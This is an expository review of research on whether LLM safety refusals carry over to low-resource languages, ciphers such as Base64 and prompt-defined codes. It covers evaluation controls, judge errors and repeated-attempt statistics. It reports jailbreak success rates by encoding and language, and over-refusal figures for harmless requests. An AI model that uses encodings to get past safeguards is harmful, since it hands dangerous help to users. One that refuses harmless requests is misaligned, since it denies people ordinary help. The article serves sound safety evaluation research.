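# Whether safety training carries over to languages and codes defined only in the prompt

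## Refusal training and the problem of unfamiliar languages and codes

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, mostly using examples in English and a few other languages that are plentiful on the web. But users can also write in Yoruba, in Morse code, or in an alphabet they have just invented and explain in the same message. A capable model may understand all of these, but whether it will still refuse the requests it would decline in English is much less certain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this problem among the gaps in scientific understanding, noting that safeguards developers add after a model's initial training may not hold for every input, such as one in a language that is uncommon in the training data. The question matters for safety and for understanding what the training taught the model.

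### How a model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. It writes by picking a probable token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation runs through a series of layers, a few dozen in the models researchers usually study. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and outputs an altered list to the next layer. The activations differ with every input, but the weights, which determine how each layer alters the activations, change only in training.

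Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. The model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and training adjusts its weights when it predicts poorly. This stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). During pretraining, a model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and anything else that helps prediction, including some ciphers that web pages use or explain.

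Refusal training follows, as a small part of what developers call post-training. In its simplest form it is fine-tuning on pairs: a harmful prompt and a refusal, mixed in with ordinary prompts and ordinary answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. For a prompt x and a target reply y of n tokens, training lowers the average of

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

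where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the reply, given everything before it. Harm appears nowhere in this expression. Any feature of the prompts that goes together with refusals in the data will help to lower the sum, be it the intent behind a request or just a turn of phrase. Much of the disagreement about unfamiliar codes comes down to which of those features the model ends up using.

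Refusal training does not take many examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The proportion is similar for Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues list 110,295 safety prompts among the 2,152,112 prompts for fine-tuning the chat version. Some companies have since moved away from plain refusals. OpenAI's o3 had refusal training, but GPT-5 Thinking had what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. If a model trained this way does not refuse, that is not necessarily a failure.

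A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a task from the prompt. For example, a model shown a few words in a made-up alphabet alongside their English equivalents may then be able to read new words in that alphabet. Researchers call this in-context learning. What the model learns this way exists only in its activations and does not carry over to the next conversation.

### Languages, known ciphers and codes that exist only in the prompt

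A natural language with little training text is still partly familiar to a model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages above 1% count as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages in the study are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Even a share below 0.1% can be a good deal of text. Safety examples in these languages are also scarce, but they exist. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that most safety methods assume English and large annotated datasets that most languages lack, but Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, have released refusal data in 60 languages. A refusal in Swahili is therefore hard to interpret,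 because the model may have carried it over from English or may have trained on refusals in Swahili.

Ciphers that occur in pretraining text raise a similar difficulty. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested all 25 shifts, GPT-4 scored 50% or better at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% at all the others. Those three shifts are also the most common in web text. A model that had learned shifting as a general rule would not show this pattern, so GPT-4 in 2023 had mostly learned particular ciphers from pages that contain them. Safety data may also include ciphers found on the web. Few developers publish those data, so an outsider who sees a model refuse a request in a famous cipher cannot tell whether it was trained to refuse requests in that cipher.

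A code defined only in the prompt rules out the possibility that safety training included examples in that code. Suppose an experimenter draws 26 random symbols after training has ended and assigns one to each letter. If the model refuses a request in this code, the refusal must have carried over from something else. This makes it the cleanest of the tests, though not a perfectly clean one. The developer could have trained the model on refusals in dozens of other invented alphabets, so this type of code may be familiar. The explanation of the code is also in ordinary English and may resemble attacks that the model met in training. Finally, testing a model that cannot learn the code reveals nothing about whether refusal carries over. GPT-4 lacked this ability in 2023, and *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that made-up ciphers absent from pretraining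 did not work on it.

### The steps between a coded request and a reply

For a refusal to carry over, the model has to learn the code from the prompt, decode the request, recognise it as harmful, and refuse. If it does not refuse, it still has to write a usable answer, perhaps also in the code, before any harm can result. "Recognise" here means only that the model's activations carry a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The steps are a way to classify failures, and a model need not perform them one at a time. It may, for example, decode and judge a request in the same few layers.

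As a harmless example, suppose developers have trained a model to decline questions about ferns. The prompt gives examples of a code that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and the user then sends "ipx ep j xbufs b gfso", which stands for "how do I water a fern".

| Step that fails | What happens | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the code | The model finds no rule, or shifts the letters the wrong way | Nonsense, a request for clarification, or a reply on some unrelated subject |
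| Decode | The rule is right but "fern" comes out as "farm" | Fluent advice on irrigating a farm |
| Recognise harm | "Fern" comes out right, but no signal marks it as off limits | Correct advice on watering ferns |
| Refuse | The signal is there but no refusal follows | Correct advice on watering ferns |
| Write the answer | The model does not refuse, but its coded reply falls apart | Half a sentence and then stray letters |

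Anyone who counts every reply that is not a refusal as a breach will wrongly count the farm reply, which never gave the forbidden information. The garbled reply is also harmless, but it shouldn't be taken as a sign that refusal training worked, because the model had already failed to refuse, and one with better command of the code would have given the fern advice.

Refusals can be just as misleading. A model that cannot read the text may reply that it cannot help, which looks like a perfect score if all the test requests are harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on text written in Unicode's bold mathematical letters. The model could not decode any of it and refused all 100 harmful requests and all 100 harmless ones.

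The third and fourth rows of the table look identical from outside the model, and Aziz and colleagues make the same point about harmful requests in low-resource languages. A researcher has to look at the activations to tell them apart. There is good reason to think that the two steps are separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one pattern of activations that goes with harmfulness and another that goes with refusal. They added each pattern to the activations while the model processed a harmless instruction, followed by the question of whether that instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from no to yes, but adding the refusal pattern mostly left it at no, even though the refusal pattern makes a model decline the instruction when no question follows it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the corresponding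 patterns in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, and argues that when two such patterns are close to independent, an input can activate one without the other.

### Mismatched generalization

The usual explanation for why refusal might not carry over comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model gains many abilities that the safety examples don't cover. When a request falls within the range of pretraining and instruction following but outside that of safety training, the model understands it and complies instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 is common on the web, and large models learn to read it, but they supposed that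 safety training was unlikely to include examples written in it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. Most of the post-training data has nothing to do with safety. This difference in volume doesn't by itself show that safety training fails to carry over. If 5% of a fine-tuning set can make a model refuse nearly all toxic prompts in plain English, then a small set can generalise, though how far is unclear.

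Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger will not solve the problem and may make it worse, since safety training must cover each new ability. In 2023, they tested two OpenAI models on 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and complied with 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plaintext. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer only because it evidently could not read the encoding, and it gave unclear replies to 91% of the requests.

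Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from a second weakness, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for instance by adding innocent-looking instructions that the model would have to break in order to refuse. Such a request can be in plain English, well within what safety training covers. Another aim overrides the refusal, whereas under mismatched generalization the refusal is never triggered. Broader safety data could in principle close a gap in coverage, but it would not change what the training optimises, which Wei and colleagues identify as the source of competing objectives.

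Experiments with codes tend to mix the effect of the code with the effect of the prompt that introduces it. The prompt normally tells the model to work in the code, so a refusal in plain English goes against that instruction. The prompts that Yuan and colleagues used also included unsafe sample replies. When a model complies under those conditions, the cause may be the code, the instructions, or the examples.

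Mismatched generalization is therefore best treated as a starting hypothesis, and the researchers who proposed it presented it that way. They could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude and had to infer what the safety examples left out. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) formalizes the idea. It splits a prompt into a concept c, which is what the prompt is about, and a query q, which is the way of asking, and it assumes that harmfulness depends only on c. The training text covers only some of the pairs (q, c) that make sense, and an attacker can vary q at will. In this scheme, a code is an extreme change of q. The formal results assume, however, that the model still responds sensibly to pairs it has never seen, and an experimenter has to check this first with a new code.

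Later work suggests that generalisation depends on more than coverage. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in drone navigation and in customer-management software. Both groups fitted the training tasks about equally well, but those with the safe teacher did considerably worse on new tasks. The study did not involve codes, but if safe behaviour is harder to generalise even from equal coverage, adding examples may help less than hoped. Refusal can also generalise far too broadly. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on harmful prompts with refusals, plus a standard set of everyday instructions with answers. The fine-tuned model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which the original had refused, so its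 refusals were not confined to inputs that resemble harmful requests.

### Familiar wording or recognised harm

There are two simple views of what refusal training teaches a model. One is that the model learns to respond to surface form, so that certain words, phrasings and formats make refusal likely. The other is that it learns to tie refusal to the harm it recognises in a request, however the request is worded. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) expresses this contrast by treating a prompt as the sum of two signals, one for its meaning and one for its superficial wording. The paper presents this as a way of thinking about prompts, not a description of separate parts of a network. The two signals nearly always occur together in plaintext, but a code removes the familiar wording and keeps the meaning, so coded requests can be used to distinguish the two views.

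If refusal depends on surface form, a model that learns a new code well should answer harmful requests in it about as readily as harmless ones, and better decoding should lead to more harmful answers. If strange-looking text is itself one of the forms that trigger refusal, the model would decline harmful and harmless requests alike. In both cases the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, shrinks towards zero. If refusal depends on the model recognising harm, the gap should stay close to its plaintext value wherever decoding succeeds, and better decoding should lead to more refusals of harmful requests.

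These predictions can be hard to tell apart when a model translates the text before answering. Many models decode better when they write out their working. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored zero for most cipher shifts when it had to answer directly and averaged 32% when it spelled out the steps. But writing out the plaintext puts the familiar wording into the model's context, where it could trigger even a refusal that depends wholly on wording. A test in which the model answers without first translating would therefore distinguish the predictions better.

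Studies of plaintext support the surface view. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one that kept the sensitive vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from their training prompts but kept the rest of the wording. Their model refused under 4% of these edited prompts before fine-tuning and 71% after. The refusal rate fell to 45% as paraphrases moved further from the original. This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because the loosest paraphrases also left out some of the people, objects and events in the request, which changed its meaning as well as its wording. The models in these studies were also small and narrowly trained, so the tendency may be weaker in commercial systems.

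Zhao and colleagues, however, found that models do hold a signal for harmfulness. Refusal can therefore draw on recognised harm, but the finding does not show that refusal training connected the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* leaves open whether such training teaches mainly a superficial habit or a deeper grasp of harm. The connection could also be partial. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports experiments on an Olmo 3 model that transplanted larger and larger portions of the activations carrying moral judgement between matched prompts. The effect on the model's stated judgement kept growing, to 0.66 of the full effect, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Such a model could decode a request written in a new code, call it harmful when asked, and still comply.

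## How to measure whether refusal carries over

A direct test, and roughly the one most attack studies use, is to write harmful requests in a code, send them to the model and count the refusals. If the model gives harmful answers, refusal has failed. A high refusal count is much weaker evidence that refusal carries over, because a model that refuses everything written in the code scores the same as one that decodes each request and refuses it because of its content.

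Suppose the model trained to decline questions about ferns also declines a coded question about them. To test whether it declined because of the topic, an experimenter can send "ipx ep j xbufs b dbduvt", which asks how to water a cactus. If the model declines that too, it may be declining any text that looks encoded.

Large benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised with known attacks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the originals. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models were robust, failed to understand the disguised text, or refused because it looked like an attack, or whether the automated judge made mistakes. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously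 safe", they advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

### The harm gap

Evaluators can send harmful requests and matched harmless ones through the same code and compute the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often. Evaluators also need to measure the gap in plain English, because a model that barely separates the two kinds of request there will have a small gap in code even if its refusal behavior carries over fully.

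Zhang and colleagues measured both in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, in plaintext and in a code that swaps some Latin letters for Cyrillic letters that look the same. The swapped text looks almost the same to a person but reaches the model as quite different tokens.

| Model | Plaintext: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | Gap |
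|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | +0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | +0.81 | 91% / 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | +0.79 | 93% / 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | +0.37 | 91% / 63% | +0.28 |

The four models look almost equally safe when judged only on harmful requests written in look-alike letters. Their refusal rates are within 8 points of each other, and four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. On harmless requests in the same letters, their refusal rates differ by 69 points. Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so we can't tell from its 99% refusal rate whether it noticed the harm. Qwen kept most of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

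Testing only harmful requests can overstate an improvement in safety or miss one. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. The gap between the two rates shrank slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Between the first and last training stages of Tülu 3, the refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, while the gap for requests in look-alike letters rose by 0.26.

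The harm gap also has a weakness, because it can narrow even if the model recognises harm as well as before. All four models refused over 90% of the harmful requests in look-alike letters, so that rate had almost no room to rise. Anything that makes a model more reluctant overall will then mostly add refusals of harmless requests, which narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out, and they withdrew an attempt to settle it by reading the models' activations. A gap of zero therefore shows that a model refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, but not whether it recognised the harm.

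The two sets of requests also have to match in everything except harm. In this study, the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone partly predicts which set a request belongs to. Comparing requests of similar length changed the gaps by at most 0.024, so length does not explain the result.

### Separating the code from its announcement

The template control separates the effect of a code from that of the prompt that introduces it. The prompt still announces the code, but the request is in ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on all four models in a fresh set of runs, so some gaps differ slightly from those above.

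| Model | Gap in plaintext | Gap with announcement only | Gap with announcement and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

Most of Llama's lost gap came from the announcement, an English sentence about encoding, with the letters unchanged. It raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. Most of Tülu's loss also came from the announcement, but Qwen hardly reacted to it, and its loss of 0.25 came from changing the letters. For Mistral, the announcement and the letter changes had opposite effects, though the announcement's effect was within the range of chance. Without this control, all of Llama's loss would have wrongly counted as a failure to carry refusal into the code.

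The control is imperfect because it tells the model that a readable request is encoded. A model might refuse because of this contradiction, and the control would then overstate the effect of a true announcement. It is still worth including, especially for prompt-defined codes, where the announcement has to contain the whole code and often worked examples.

Commercial models can also react to form alone. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to text requests and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused 63% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects, up from 12%, and GPT-4o mini refused 46%, also up from 12%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse more often. Claude and GPT-4o mini refused 2% of everyday instructions with no sensitive content, with or without the image. The test used an image rather than a code,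 but it shows why the harmless requests need to be close in subject to the harmful ones, since a control set of bland questions would have missed the effect in those two models.

### How far the result extends

Zhang and colleagues also tried Unicode's mathematical bold letters, which every model except Mistral could read. Llama, whose gap had vanished under look-alike letters, now refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Qwen's gap was +0.77, close to its plaintext value. The total loss of the harm gap was therefore specific to Llama with look-alike letters, and doesn't support a claim that codes in general erase it.

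A study should report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests as well as the gap between them, because the gap can be similar even when the rates are very different. In the same runs, Tülu's gap was +0.38 in bold letters and +0.42 in look-alike letters. But it refused only 44% of the harmful requests in bold, while in look-alikes it refused 93% of them and about half of the harmless ones.

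The models were small, and with 100 requests in each condition, differences below about 0.15 are unreliable. Only two of the seven codes passed the researchers' checks on more than one model, and the researchers had tuned those checks on the same 200 requests. Both codes are standard Unicode substitutions that also occur on the web, so the study has no results for codes that a model first encounters in the prompt, though its method is useful for testing them.

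### Checking that the model can read the code

A harm gap means little if the model cannot decode the text. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) sorted replies into four groups: harmful compliance, safe response, failure to understand, and unclear. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 22.87% of 300 requests in plaintext and 0.13% of the same requests in Base64. However, 65.60% of the Base64 replies were failures to understand, so counting only harmful answers would overstate the improvement in safety. In one case, Mistral 7B claimed to have decoded a harmful request and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

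Of the 343 replies that had been harmful in plaintext, 299 became failures to understand and 34 became safe responses. Some of those 34 are doubtful, because Maddula counted any brief refusal as safe, and a brief refusal does not show that the model understood the request. The study also included no harmless requests for comparison.

The usual decoding check is a separate prompt that asks the model to write out the message in ordinary English. Experimenters need to run it on both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that decodes one set better than the other could show a harm gap for that reason alone. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues first checked only the harmful set and later added the harmless one. The two decoding rates were within 0.02 of each other in fifteen of sixteen combinations of model and code. The exception was Tülu with look-alike letters,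 which decoded harmful requests at a rate of 0.88 and harmless ones at 0.78, a difference too small to explain its harm gap.

The check can also fail because a model decodes a harmful sentence but refuses to write it out, which looks like an inability to decode. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) compared how well models from 2024 decoded harmless and harmful texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of harmless texts exactly from a Caesar cipher, but only 64% of harmful instructions. On the harmful instructions, its score for partial overlap with the original was almost the same as its score for exact matches. This suggests the model decoded each instruction either fully or not at all, as it would if it were refusing some of them.

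With Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58% while partial overlap stayed at 0.89. Small decoding errors would explain most of that drop. An exact-match rule can therefore considerably understate how well a model decodes, and Zhang and colleagues had to reclassify 328 of their results after relaxing theirs. The harmless texts that Maskey and colleagues used also differed from the harmful ones in length and style, so refusal may not explain all of the difference in results.

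Partial decoding is another difficulty, because a model may understand enough of a request to answer it without being able to restate it in full. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, reported both decoding and attack success for several ciphers. GPT-4o decoded every request in Base64, yet their judge counted only 10% of the attacks as successful. In another cipher, Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded 8% of requests, and the judge counted 66% of the attacks as successful. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and concluded that the models had inferred the meaning from fragments. Misjudged replies could also explain part of the difference.

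When no check can show whether a model decoded a prompt, the right entry is "unmeasured". *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied two safety classifiers, models that label a prompt safe or unsafe before a chat model sees it. The paper's probe gave no reliable result on real ciphers. Recording those cases as "not decoded" would have implied, without evidence, that the classifiers could not read the ciphers.

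### Errors in judging the replies

Most studies use another language model, called a judge, to sort the replies. Coded prompts produce some odd replies that ordinary judges handle badly. A common one is an echo, in which the model only repeats the coded text. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* had instructions to count echoes and irrelevant replies as refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,500 bare pieces of coded text, none containing a refusal, and it labelled every one a refusal. Two other models labelled a sample of replies and classed roughly half or more of the judge's "refusals" as echoes or irrelevant replies.

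To see whether echoes distort a result, the researchers recalculated each harm gap without them. For the final Tülu model, the gap in look-alike letters fell only from +0.46 to +0.45. In a code that puts invisible characters between the letters, the gap rose from +0.46 to +0.69 without echoes, but fell to +0.24 when echoes were counted as non-refusals. The researchers do not treat the second code as reliable evidence. All these figures still include irrelevant replies.

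The opposite error is to treat any reply without a refusal as a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into low-resource languages and scored the replies of three small models. A search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a stricter judge, which checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave 2.7%. Of 50 replies from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Studies differ in whether they count such echoes as refusals or as successful attacks.

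More capable judges don't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a harm judge that flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plaintext requests, so they reported no attack success rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three chat models acting as judges caught 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful.

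*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges were, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance on replies to attacks, based on 6,642 human labels. Its sample contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The figure therefore reflects accuracy on hard cases more than accuracy over a whole experiment, though coded replies are likely to include many hard cases.

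Judge errors matter most when they differ between the conditions a study compares. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the average measured rate as

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true share of harmful answers, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that half of a model's answers are harmful in plaintext and half in code. If the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on plaintext answers, it reports 46%. If it has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on coded ones, it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, and the model behaves the same in both, but the code appears to have made it less safe. Testing a judge on English replies is therefore not enough when the model answers in code.

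### Repeated attempts

Attack studies often send the same request several times, or in several codes, and count it as a success if any attempt draws a harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in six independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, even though it is no more likely to fail on any single attempt. At 1% per attempt, the chance reaches 98% after 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one.

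They also asked Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, each request 50 times in plain English, without any attack but with more random sampling than usual. It gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, though a different judge scored the answers. A code that succeeds on 80% of requests after 50 attempts may therefore add very little beyond repetition. The fair baseline is the plaintext request, repeated equally often with the same sampling settings.

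The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. In practice some requests nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which the next calculation follows, lets p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests with no success after N attempts is then

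[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the average chance per attempt is still 20%, but most requests lie near one extreme or the other. Six attempts now give about 41%. If a fifth of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, six attempts would give only 20%. For a given average, 74% is the most that six independent attempts on each request can produce, so nobody can work out a repeated-attempt rate from a single-attempt average alone.

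Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would count an attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if no reply were harmful. They also sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once according to the search for refusal phrases, and half did according to the stricter judge. In an informal reading by hand, the figure was about 42%, so repetition exposed real failures, but far fewer than the phrase search counted. Differences between requests also matter, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* offers a way to model them when a study publishes results for each request.

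### Controls for a sound test

A few harmful answers, confirmed by a careful reader, are enough to show that refusal can fail in a code. A study needs much more evidence to show how often refusal fails, or that it carries over.

| Control | What else could explain the result without it |
|---|---|
| The same requests in plaintext | The model treats these requests the same way in any format |
| Matched harmless requests in the code | The model refuses everything in that format |
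| Template control | The model reacts to the announcement |
| Decoding check on both sets of requests | The model cannot read the code, or reads one set better |
| Judge tested on coded replies, with echoes counted separately | The judge mistakes echoes or nonsense for refusals or harmful answers |
| Equal numbers of attempts in every condition | Extra attempts produced the extra successes |

For a prompt-defined code, the experimenter should also draw the symbols at random and keep unsafe sample replies out of the prompt.

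Published attack studies rarely include the second control. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that disguise the input and found only one in which the researchers, Handa and colleagues, sent a set of harmless requests through their own ciphers and reported how often the replies were wrongly flagged. Wei and colleagues included a single harmless prompt in 2023. Most of these studies can therefore show that refusal failed on particular requests, but their high refusal rates are weak evidence that refusal carried over.

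## Natural languages with little training data

When a request is translated into a natural language, the prompt can contain the request alone, without an explanation of the language or a key. Studies of translated requests therefore avoid one difficulty of coded prompts, where the model may be reacting to the explanation. But the model may still understand a rare language poorly, and the translation itself may be wrong.

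### First results, from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve other languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and sorted them by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. The table gives their results for English, the four languages they class as low-resource, and Bengali, which had the highest rate of harmful answers among the other eight.

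| Language | Harmful answer | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so it reflects four tries at each request. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu. If the four attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates in the table, 84% of requests would draw at least one harmful answer.

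Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three each with high, medium and low amounts of training data. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4 classified the replies after machine translation into English, with a separate class for irrelevant or incoherent ones. GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then current both gave harmful answers to under 1% of the English requests. ChatGPT's rate was 4.34% in high-resource languages, 11.32% in medium-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 3.60%, 4.13% and 10.16%.

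These figures are much lower than those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, but the two studies found similar rates in Bengali, which both tested on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Deng and colleagues found 12.7% harmful answers, while Yong and colleagues, who used different requests and machine translation, found 13.3%. Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, but Yong and colleagues classify it as mid-resource. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies probably comes from their choice of languages, though a match in one language is weak evidence for that.

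### Sixty languages in 2026

Neuwinger and colleagues ran a far larger test in October 2026. They started with 200 English requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A language model replaced the few words that make each request harmful with labelled blanks, translated the remaining template, and filled the blanks in the target language. Other models checked the results at each stage. Each template also had two paraphrases, and each of the three versions could be filled in five ways, so a request could have up to 15 variants in every language.

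In the fern example, "how do I water a fern" becomes "how do I water a [plant]". Filling the blank with another fern gives an ordinary translated request, a fern that grows where people speak the language gives a culturally localized one, and a cactus gives a matched harmless one. In the real data, the local fillings are things like groups, institutions and historical events, taken from a list that a model generated for each language.

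Fifteen safety experts reviewed samples of the requests in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals that count as over-refusal may be reasonable.

The first four columns of figures below give the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, and the last gives over-refusal.

| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localized | Harmless requests refused |
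|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

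Olmo is the clearest case of refusal that does not carry over. It gave no harmful answers to the original requests and almost none to the English templates, so the rewriting is not to blame for the 13.7% in translation. Qwen stayed below 1% throughout and refused few of the harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B matches it on harmful requests but turned down almost a third of the harmless ones. (The judge came from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, which may have favored it.)

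Llama failed more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Most of that difference comes from the rewriting, since the same templates had a failure rate of 8.0% in English. The rest is an average over 59 very different languages, 15 of which had failure rates above 8.0%. Differences in over-refusal between languages help explain the pattern.

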